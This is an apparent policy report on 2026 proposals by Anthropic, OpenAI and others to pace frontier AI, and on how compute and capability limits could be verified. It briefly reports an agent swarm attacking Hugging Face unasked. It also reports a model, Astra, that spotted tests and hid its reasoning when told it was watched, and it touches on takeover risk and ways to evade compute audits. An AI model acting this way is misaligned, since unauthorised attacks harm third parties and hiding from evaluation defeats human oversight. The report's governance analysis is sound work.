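In June 2026 Anthropic said that an ability to slow AI development worldwide would "likely be a good thing", according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima. Scientific American reported that the company planned to bring together governments, researchers and rival companies to work out whether a coordinated slowdown was practical. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, calls Anthropic's position a pledge it would never have to keep, because it applied only if every rival also slowed down.

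In July employees of AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", which may put pressure on their employers but doesn't commit them to anything. Two months later Anthropic's chief executive took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that companies had to slow the rate at which they made models more capable so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he didn't explain how he reached this forecast.

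Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, close to what an employee has.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

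He said that this did not mean halting training. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. For the second, Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing developers could discuss joint limits without breaking competition law. According to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026), the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed variations of his plan within hours. OpenAI also promised to let independent evaluators in (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Evaluators were the only part of the plan that a company could introduce without waiting for anyone else, so endorsing the rest committed the other companies to very little.

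### The limits Amodei wants in law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November), Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess a new model's risks when they began training it, when they began using it internally, and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it, and regulators could block its training, use or release if the risk was unacceptable. Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators. The law's last two parts would limit how fast companies could develop AI.

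Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to develop the next frontier models. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. He wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its own successor with no human involvement. He thinks today's systems can't do this but may be able to soon. He compares the wait to a "control rod" in a reactor (quoted in Gupta, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*).

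Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version on itself. The difference between the three lengths would matter greatly if AI development became very fast. If each model had to help build the next one, and building took no time, a 90-day wait would allow about four generations of models a year, a 60-day wait about six and a 14-day wait about 26. Building a frontier model still takes much longer than that, and researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait. For now, a company would lose only the extra help the new model could have given. It would lose more as AI took over more of the research.

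The other restriction is a capability limit. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei considered a law that could either cap the compute companies use to make models more capable or block models that pass a certain level of ability without matching safeguards. He prefers the second design, with a qualified agency setting the levels. He proposes no specific levels, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes.

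One practical argument for his choice is that a company can get around a compute cap by finding more efficient methods. His choice would also suit a developer that expects its safety work to succeed, because a capability threshold, unlike a compute cap, lets a company continue once its safeguards are good enough. A company whose safeguards were always ready on time would never have to stop. How much the limit constrained companies would therefore depend mostly on how strictly the agency judged their safeguards.

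Anthropic has asked Congress for something much weaker. In October, a draft bill leaked that the company had been promoting to lawmakers. Tech Trenches reports that under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model, and it would have to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state laws on AI safety. Anthropic said it would revise that part, and Amodei wrote in his November essay that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

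The draft is probably better evidence than the essay of what Anthropic would accept, because legislators could have enacted its wording, although the company may have thought that only a modest bill could pass. Charlie Bullock of LawAI argued that Anthropic's lobbying aims at minimal oversight, according to Diario TI.

### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published a statement signed by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. It proposes limits on how smart superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may become relative to people, which could rise as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first, they would have to show that people could still monitor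 the model, because more capable models have been harder to monitor. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

OpenAI's statement goes further than Amodei's proposal in one respect. OpenAI argues that people might lose control even of a perfectly aligned system, one that does what its developers intend, if it were far beyond their understanding. Good safeguards alone would then not justify building it. But the statement doesn't specify how far beyond human ability would be too far, when the limits should begin or who would enforce them. OpenAI says that applying the standards will always take some judgement, which is probably true, but each developer will be judging itself unless someone else is given that responsibility.

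OpenAI also says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. This promise would constrain OpenAI only if somebody concluded that a planned model would take that control away, and OpenAI doesn't say who would make that judgment.

| Limit | Size | Who enforces it | Exceptions and ways out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay of its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic | Anthropic decides when it is ready |
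| Anthropic's own waiting period | 14 days | Anthropic | Safety work is exempt, and the wait is an experiment |
| Amodei's proposed legal wait | 60–90 days at first | A US agency | Narrow exceptions for safety work |
| Amodei's capability thresholds | No values | A US agency | A company with matching safeguards can continue |
| OpenAI's limits on superintelligence | No values | Not stated | Limits rise with better safety methods and human abilities |

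### The positions of other developers

In July, Google DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, proposed his own gate for frontier models, and he later endorsed a variation of Amodei's September plan. Google continued to release models quickly, bringing out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals. These releases don't contradict the endorsement, since Amodei had not asked for a halt, but they make it hard to tell what Google has done differently.

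Elon Musk of xAI responded to the September essay with "Dario is right". In that reply he endorsed a limit, the first step of acceptance, but didn't say which limit xAI would obey or who should enforce it.

Freedom Bunker reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, told developers to police themselves without anyone's permission or a cartel. That is consistent with Meta's earlier refusal to sign the European Code of Practice. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, has since said that people must not agree to hand society over to AI, but he also did not propose a limit in that remark.

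Nvidia signed the White House Accord, but the accord sets no ceiling on compute. A worldwide cap could reduce demand for Nvidia's main product, so the company would have a stronger commercial reason to oppose a cap than to oppose safety tests on its customers' models.

Reactions in China came mainly from the state. *Global Times*, a state newspaper, described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and exclude China from governing the technology, according to Alberto. The plan combined slower development with tighter export controls, so this reaction is poor evidence of how Chinese companies would respond to a limit that treated everyone alike. Some limits could be especially disruptive for these companies. Chinese developers published the weights of new flagship models nearly every month in 2026, and they can't take back weights that others have copied. A rule requiring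 long testing before release would disrupt them more than it would disrupt developers that keep their weights private and can withdraw a model later.

### What did holding back cost?

OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks in August 2026, after finding that a new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. It used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, calls the decision to pause expensive and admirable, but reports that OpenAI then released Astra even though safety testers said they couldn't tell whether it was safe. The testers had found that Astra could recognise a test about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when they told it that someone was reading.

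In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work. The company says this came "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure. It also shelved a planned release that autumn. Withholding a model from customers costs revenue, but the company may still be able to use the model in its own research. Freedom Bunker cites people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic who said both had unreleased models far more capable than anything they had shipped. A limit that covered only releases would still let developers use such models to speed up the next round of development.

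Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, when a model acquires its basic abilities. Anthropic said it wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and that no safety incident had caused the delay. It will wait longer if progress is unsatisfactory in January, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026).

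Amodei called the delay substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week halt would erase nearly half of a three-month lead. But Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. On 9 November it released its most powerful models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, with Mythos available only to approved organisations. Anthropic's Dianne Penn told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing."

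Besides delaying a training run by at least six weeks, Anthropic postponed the general release of some frontier models until it could detect misuse better. It also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow. Many of those already moved came from the teams that train and run its models, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). These moves could slow Anthropic for longer than the training delay if the staff don't return to their old jobs.

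Even so, the delay was small compared with how much Anthropic had sped up. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a company that stopped all capabilities research for six weeks would still make about 77 per cent more progress in a year than at the old pace.

Anthropic's share price is little help in judging how much the delay hurt the company. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, and they rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to an Associated Press report in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But Tech Trenches points out that many index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons. Amodei has said that Anthropic probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead by holding back the Mythos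 models earlier in the year. That would be a larger sacrifice than the six-week delay, but it is also the company's own estimate.

### What could outsiders confirm?

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or is likely to see when it starts. Tech Trenches makes this complaint but still believes a delay took place. Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, said the company had postponed pretraining for more than a month to protect its weights, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The prospectus also warned investors that safety measures could slow Anthropic relative to its competitors. The company had therefore decided on a delay at least five weeks before Amodei presented it as an example of pacing.

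The 14-day wait is harder to check. During the wait, Anthropic may use a new model for safety research but not for capabilities research, and it decides which category a project falls into. A tool for finding faults in training code, for example, could serve both purposes. Amodei says an evaluator could judge such cases, but he doesn't say that anyone will check compliance with the wait.

METR has had more access than most outsiders. It worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says developers have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He still thinks letting evaluators in is good.

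Giving evaluators access may also achieve little if no one can punish the company for ignoring them. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish them. Some evaluators are also paid by the company they evaluate. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. Accenture could be slow to criticise a client that pays it this much.

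Amodei accepts much of this argument and proposes making the rules compulsory. He wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he argued that even one company backing out of its voluntary commitments could endanger the public.

### Would the limits protect the leading companies?

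Many critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would hurt its competitors more than itself. Il Foglio describes the September plan as a way of raising rivals' costs, in which Anthropic accepts evaluators voluntarily and then asks governments to impose them on everyone else. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was already winning the race it wanted to slow. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

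Amodei replies that his law would exempt smaller companies by covering only frontier developers. That answers part of the objection, since a start-up far behind the frontier would face no new costs. But as it approached the frontier, it would have to pay for tests and evaluators, probably with much less money than Anthropic has.

The waiting period could instead help companies just below the frontier catch up. A leading company would have to keep its best model out of capabilities research for up to 90 days, while a company just below the frontier could use its own new model immediately. One critic quoted by Freedom Bunker accused Anthropic of having fallen behind and wanting its rivals to wait. Critics disagree about who would benefit, and the answer probably depends on where an agency set the threshold.

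The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the accusation of regulatory capture. He argues that companies usually capture regulation slowly and in private, whereas the debate over AI is public and voters are wary of the industry, according to UA.News. Publicity makes it harder to write favours for companies into law, but it protects less against favours in technical standards, which few voters will read.

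An antitrust waiver carries a more direct danger because companies that could legally agree to improve their products more slowly could also spend less on competing and keep prices higher. They might make the same agreement because they fear a catastrophe, so outsiders would struggle to tell which motive was behind it. The problem would be smaller if a public agency set the pace after hearing from customers and smaller rivals.

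### China and the White House

A slowdown that bound only American developers might let Chinese ones catch up. Amodei puts the American lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If each 90-day wait delayed progress by a full 90 days, two waits would erase a six-month lead. The actual delay would be shorter because other research would continue, but a company would face a new wait with every major model.

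Amodei wants to slow China too, by blocking shipments of chips and chip-making equipment, stopping Chinese companies from using American data centres remotely, and protecting model weights and research secrets from theft. American companies could then be more careful.

The New Indian Express article *Who gets to set AI's speed?* casts doubt on whether this would work. It cites researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, who modeled a two-player race. In one version, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. A greater fear of catastrophe on the follower's side ends this situation in the model, but a shortage of chips does not. Export controls could still slow the sprint, but they might also make the Chinese government less willing to cooperate.

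In September President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. He also said that "whoever wins AI, wins". David Sacks, who advises him on technology, argued that if Amodei truly believed frontier AI could end humanity, he should not be running Anthropic. Amodei's essays contain a reply to Sacks. He thinks that developers can build AI safely, that careful companies can lead others towards better practices, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

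Calling for a law that requires a slowdown is also less risky for a company while Trump opposes one, because the law may never pass. Amodei has been much more specific about limits on China. He named three chip export bills he wants Congress to approve, but in his essay he doesn't name a bill, sponsor or committee for the speed limit on companies like his own.

### A national law, an industry standard or an international body?

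Anthropic's clearest support is for a national law. Even in September, when Amodei was still asking for an antitrust waiver, he called regulation of all American frontier developers the most effective way to set the pace, because it would also bind companies that didn't want to cooperate.

In its November statement, OpenAI asks for shared standards among developers and gives governments no specific role, though this doesn't mean it would oppose a law. It mainly complains about having to make costly safety decisions without knowing whether other developers work to comparable standards. If this is an assurance game, in which each developer would follow the standards if it trusted the others to do the same, reliable information about rivals might be enough to solve the problem. If some rivals would cheat anyway, OpenAI's proposal offers no remedy, because it doesn't specify what would happen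 to a company that broke the standards.

Support for an international limit is weaker and less specific. Amodei's third step is coordination between governments. According to The New Indian Express, he described four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. His model for a speed limit on self-improvement was the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles, which had no industry members. None of his three steps or five principles gives companies a seat on an international body or gives such a body power over them.

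A company could sincerely support an American regulator and still reject an international one. International inspectors would need to learn about its models and research methods, and Amodei wants to keep that knowledge from China. He might accept an agency in Washington that could block a training run, but object to a body in which Chinese officials could vote to block one.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a much stricter limit than either company has proposed. Their bill would permanently outlaw superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He says authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose AI's benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely.

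thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if all the relevant parties joined. An international body that could hold China to the same limit would remove the first of his reasons. It would leave the other two, so Anthropic might still resist a long pause even if every rival had to stop.

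## How could a body check a limit, and what would companies have to reveal?

A company may be more willing to accept a limit if inspectors can check whether its rivals are keeping to it. But it might still refuse, because inspectors who check its own data centres may learn how it builds its models.

In the assurance game set out earlier, a company that thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival will keep to the limit earns more by breaking it, $1.6 billion on average. If inspections raised that chance to 80 per cent, the company would keep to the limit and earn $4 billion on average. Inspections would be worth $2.4 billion to the company, and it would refuse them if it expected leaked secrets to cost more than that.

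How much a company has to reveal depends partly on what the body measures. The body could measure the compute used in one training run, the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research, or a model's capabilities.

### Counting the compute in one training run

A company and an inspector could in good faith calculate different compute totals for the same training run, even though a cap on single runs looks the easiest to check because it needs only one number per model. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance, for example, leaves both discarded versions of a model and recomputation out of the count. Developers often save memory during training by deleting intermediate results and calculating them again later. The Forum reasons that these repeated operations don't make the model more capable.

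If a developer repeated the whole prediction step, training would take about eight operations per parameter and token instead of six. The run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP from the first section would then use 1.2 × 10^25. A meter on the chips would measure that higher total, which exceeds a cap of 10^25. A company following the Forum's guidance would still report 9 × 10^24, which is under the cap.

The Forum also counts every operation equally, however many bits each number has. The American export rule for chips multiplies operations by the number of bits, so an inspector using that method would count an 8-bit run as half the size of a 16-bit run with the same number of operations. The Forum accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5 per cent. It also counts separately trained models separately, even when they work together in one product.

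These recommendations suit the Forum's purpose of deciding which models need closer safety checks, but they do not resolve problems that academic work on compute limits has raised. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that European, American and British policies have all relied on compute figures that companies report themselves. None of the three has an independent technical way to check that a figure is accurate or that a company has declared every relevant run. Ansari also warns that a threshold can miss both training that a company spreads across several reporting boundaries and models that build on earlier ones. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a new model on the answers of another, usually larger, model. Counting only the new model's training leaves out much of the compute behind its abilities.

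A broader count would close some of these gaps, but it would be harder to apply. If a company used one large model to help train 20 smaller ones, the body would have to decide whether to add the large model's compute to each smaller model's total, divide it among them or count it once. The body would also need records of experiments and earlier models that companies could keep private under a narrow count. Even the narrow count relies on information that companies often keep secret, because the formula for training compute uses the number of parameters and the amount of training data. Counting chip-days instead would reveal how much hardware a company had used to train one model, and for how long.

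Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, raises a different objection to rules that only delay training runs. A company that can't start a large run can still use its chips to find better training methods. Once it gets approval, it could apply all the improvements at once, which might cause a sudden jump in the AI's abilities. In the meantime, spies or rivals could also obtain the unused methods.

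### Capping the share of compute spent on capabilities research

Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Two of his colleagues want to limit the research itself. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly publish how they divide their compute, and then move most of it away from capabilities research. The disclosure would work in four steps:

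1. The company logs every job on its chips. The log records the chip-hours, the type of chip, the person or account responsible and, for most jobs, the model or data involved. It also links each job to any others that it started.
2. The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit and estimates how much of its hardware was idle. AI systems and staff then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else.
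3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it classed as non-capabilities work.
4. An independent auditor checks the disclosure.

In Dean and Larsen's example of a company that isn't holding back, capabilities research uses 64 per cent of compute. Serving customers uses 19 per cent, but 2 of those 19 points also count towards capabilities because the company trains on the results, which brings the capabilities total to 66 per cent. These figures are illustrative, and no company has confirmed that it divides its compute this way.

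Suppose such a company uses 10 billion GPU-hours a year, about what 1.1 million chips would supply running nonstop. (GPUs are the chips most often used for AI.) A 15 per cent cap would cut its capabilities compute from 6.6 billion hours to 1.5 billion, a fall of 77 per cent. That is much deeper than anything AI developers have so far accepted from an outside body.

The company could still use the rest of its chips. Dean and Larsen give an example of a slower pace that leaves 20 per cent for capabilities and raises the share serving customers from 19 to 51 per cent. A developer with customers waiting for capacity could earn a good deal from the change. One with few customers would have less use for the freed chips, so the same cap could cost two companies very different amounts.

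On the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (rapid progress driven by AI improving AI) by roughly a year. They think a year would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover and should be used to set up a more lasting policy. Nobody has tried the proposal, and they published it quickly and say they aren't very confident in any particular detail, so the estimate is best treated as a rough guess.

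Dean and Larsen count any work that makes models more capable as capabilities research, even if it also makes them safer. This makes it harder for a company to relabel its research, but some safety projects would use up part of the 15 per cent. They admit that they can't define the category sharply, but they think the exact boundary matters little as long as work outside it can't add much to capabilities.

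The random sample would be a good way to expose large errors in how a company sorted its work. Suppose a tenth of the compute that a company labels as non-capabilities work should count towards the cap. If auditors choose 30 projects in proportion to the compute they use, they have a 96 per cent chance of picking at least one that the company has mislabelled. If only a hundredth is mislabelled, the chance falls to 26 per cent, but it rises to about 95 per cent over ten independent samples. The auditors would still need to understand AI research to recognise a mislabelled project.

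They would also have to be sure they had seen all of the company's compute. Lifland argues that almost any limit short of switching off the chips needs this check, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored hardware. The waiting period that Amodei wants before a company uses a new model in its own research needs it too. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (posting as elifland and romeo, 2026) judge a compute cap about as good as such a delay or slightly better, and would combine the two if politics allowed. Their own group proposed the cap, so they have an interest in the comparison.

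### What an error of 6 per cent could hide

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, since companies under a real cap would have strong reasons to cheat. With additional measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent even under that pressure. Their summary doesn't make clear whether this means 6 percentage points of all the company's compute or 6 per cent of the reported figure. For a company that has 10 billion GPU-hours and reports using its full 15 per cent cap, the error would be about 600 million GPU-hours on the first reading and 90 million on the second.

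| | 6 percentage points of all compute | 6 per cent of the reported figure |
|---|---|---|
| Hours that could stay hidden | 0.6 billion | 0.09 billion |
| Hidden hours as a share of the cap | 40% | 6% |
| True share if the company reports 15% | up to 21% | up to 15.9% |
| Highest report that guarantees a true share of 15% | 9% | about 14.2% |

If the error is relative, a body could largely ignore it. If it is in percentage points, the body would have to either tolerate a large hidden programme or lower the reported cap to 9 per cent, which would cut an honest company's allowance by two fifths. A body would be wise to plan for the larger error until it had run its own test of the audit.

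Dean and Larsen also expect some risks to remain even with good reporting, including executives who lie and staff who mislead their own management. They suggest putting the disclosure in documents where a false statement brings legal liability, such as a company's financial reports. A chief executive who had to vouch for the numbers might check them more carefully than an outside auditor could.

### Measuring ability by perplexity

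A limit on ability would avoid much of this accounting, because the body would test the finished model without asking how the company had made it. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity for this purpose in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. At each point in a test document, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and its perplexity depends on how much probability it gave to the token that really came next. Researchers usually report the logarithm:

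log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Here n is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to the right token. A model that always gave the right token a 100 per cent chance would score 0, and one that always gave it a 50 per cent chance would score 0.69.

GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A recent model that began solving open problems in mathematics scored about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as in the formula, the typical probability assigned to the right token rose from 37 to 47 per cent between GPT-3.5 and the recent model. So small changes in the score can accompany large changes in what a model can do. Pachocki expects further powerful abilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

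Developers might be allowed to pass his first limit once there is a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's scores fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the older rate but less than five months at the newer one, so a limit of 0.70 could stop OpenAI's next large model.

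Scores from different companies are hard to compare, partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-character file equally well, and the sum in the formula comes to 250 for both. A model whose system splits the file into 250 tokens scores 1.0, while one whose system splits it into 200 longer tokens scores 1.25 and looks much worse. Dividing the sum by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, because both models would score 0.25.

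Choosing the test text is harder. OpenAI measures its models on code from its own internal codebase. A rival's model might do worse on that code just because its training data contained less similar code, and OpenAI is unlikely to share the code for a fair test. Public text would be easier to share, but a model may have been trained on it. The body could write or collect its own secret test text. Companies would then have to let it run the versions of their models from before any fine-tuning, which they rarely show to outsiders.

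Perplexity also misses part of what makes a model capable. OpenAI acknowledges that teaching a model to reason step by step greatly improves its abilities without lowering its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the measure leaves out at least half of what matters. He notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A perplexity limit would have captured little of the progress between them, which came mostly from training after the first stage.

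The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the sudden change in OpenAI's graph may be an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, because the test used little text. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, since some text is impossible to predict. As models approach it, smaller changes in the score will correspond to larger gains in ability, so a body would find it harder to decide where to set the next limit.

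Mowshowitz would start by having each company publish the trend in its own models' scores, which doesn't require comparisons between companies. A body could then see which developers were speeding up, though it couldn't yet hold them to a common ceiling. Even a trend has commercial value. AI companies usually guard such figures as trade secrets, and no other developer's scores are available, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. OpenAI said that publishing its scores showed competitors more clearly where it stood, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Its decision shows that a frontier developer will give up some secrecy to support a common standard, at least when it chooses what to publish.

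### What inspectors could use now

Researchers writing in 2025 and 2026 are fairly optimistic about measuring how much compute a company has, but less so about proving how the company uses it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among what inspectors could verify now or in the near future. One reason is that only a few companies have enough compute to matter. Ansari reviewed 20 verification methods and rated how close each was to use. The table shows his ratings for five of them and the information each method could expose.

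| Method | How ready it is | What it can show | What else it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing records | Usable now | Chip-hours and types of chip | Size and timing of a company's projects |
| Power monitoring | Usable now for rough checks | Whether a site is doing heavy computing | Expansion plans and equipment failures |
| Automatic sorting of workloads | Usable now if the company cooperates | Whether a job is AI training | Pattern of a company's experiments |
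| Identity checks on customers | Needs some engineering and coordination | Who is renting large amounts of compute | Business relationships and planned uses |
| Meters built into chips | Needs years of research | Number of operations performed | Pace of research, depending on the design |

The methods that are ready have clear limits. Billing records don't cover chips in a company's own buildings, and power monitoring can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested whether companies could fool it. Dean and Larsen's auditors would also have a harder task than recognising AI training. Nearly all the work in a frontier developer's data centre is AI, so they would need to work out which of it made future models more capable.

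Even software that is 95 per cent accurate can produce many false alarms when the activity it looks for is rare. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 jobs on a shared cluster are AI training, and the software correctly classifies 95 per cent of the training jobs and 95 per cent of the others. It would flag 95 training jobs and wrongly flag 95 others, so half of its alarms would be false.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that an agreement could quickly collapse if inspectors treated every technical fault as deliberate cheating. But if they accepted every fault as an excuse, cheating would be less risky. The paper recommends testing the system for common false alarms beforehand and agreeing on a procedure for investigating the rest, in which the inspected side reveals more at each stage. A company that had done nothing wrong might then have to reveal some secrets to clear itself of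 suspicion.

Chip meters could give stronger evidence. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but its designers meant the counters for finding faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a company determined to cheat. A design that is harder to cheat would put a separate monitoring processor next to the AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant case. Ansari cites estimates that leading chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop built-in controls, and that enough of the new chips would take another four years to come into use. The whole process would take five and a half to eight years, far too long for a cap that starts in January 2027. An early cap would have to rely mainly on companies' logs, billing records and human auditors.

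*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues more hopefully that countries could verify compliance with rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would add simple monitoring devices to existing data centres instead of waiting for new AI chips. It would also need a special data centre that both sides had checked and trusted, where computers could analyse confidential records without revealing their contents.

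None of these more advanced tools is ready today, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a review whose author describes himself as a non-expert and relied heavily on AI for research. He thinks a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting down data centres and checking on them with inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let data centres keep serving customers during a pause. Companies would then lose far less by accepting one, which may be their strongest commercial reason to help develop the tools.

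### The price of being inspected

Companies can publish documents without revealing much secret information, but the documents prove little. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims about model performance, safety and reliability in public documents from 12 developers. Readers could directly verify only 21 per cent of the claims from the information released with them.

The more access an inspector has, the more they learn about a company beyond whether it is complying. To check that a training run stayed below a threshold, an inspector might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* points out that this information could also reveal a company's bottlenecks and how it organises its most valuable work. If the site also serves the military, a foreign inspector might learn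 how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power.

Releasing only summary figures would reduce what companies reveal, but some information would still get out. Even if a company reported only that each run was within the limit, the reports could show how often it runs experiments. Rivals could combine them with satellite images, job advertisements and electricity use, and might learn more from the same records years later, with better AI to analyse them. Chemical companies could keep many of their secrets from inspectors, but this is harder for AI companies when the records that prove compliance contain the secrets.

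A company may let outsiders see internal data but limit what they publish, as Anthropic did with METR. METR saw measurements from several stages of training and data on how much compute each stage used. According to a German translation of METR's report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, Anthropic said its redactions removed confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but it acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. A rival deciding whether to hold back would also have to rely on METR's judgement, and might want more evidence.

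The War on the Rocks article argues that a monitoring system should be able to separate proof of compliance from all other information, and should let the inspected side check what information left the building. The special data centre that both sides trusted would be one way to attempt this. The article says it is still conjecture whether any system could do this against a determined government.

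Even with better technology, governments might still argue over how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each inspection was also a chance to spy. Neither number came from a technical calculation, and the two sides never agreed. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that would have required inspectors on the ground.

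## Which features of a body make companies more likely to comply?

Companies are most likely to keep to a limit if inspectors can detect a breach, national law punishes it and rivals face the same rule. Giving companies a vote may make them more willing to join a body, but they can also use that vote to weaken the limit. Few international bodies let companies vote alongside governments, though one that oversees private security firms does.

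### Private security companies with a vote

The International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) in Geneva monitors companies that supply guards, often in countries at war. Its code covers, for example, when guards may use force. The code followed an outcry after guards from the American company Blackwater killed 17 civilians in Baghdad in 2007.

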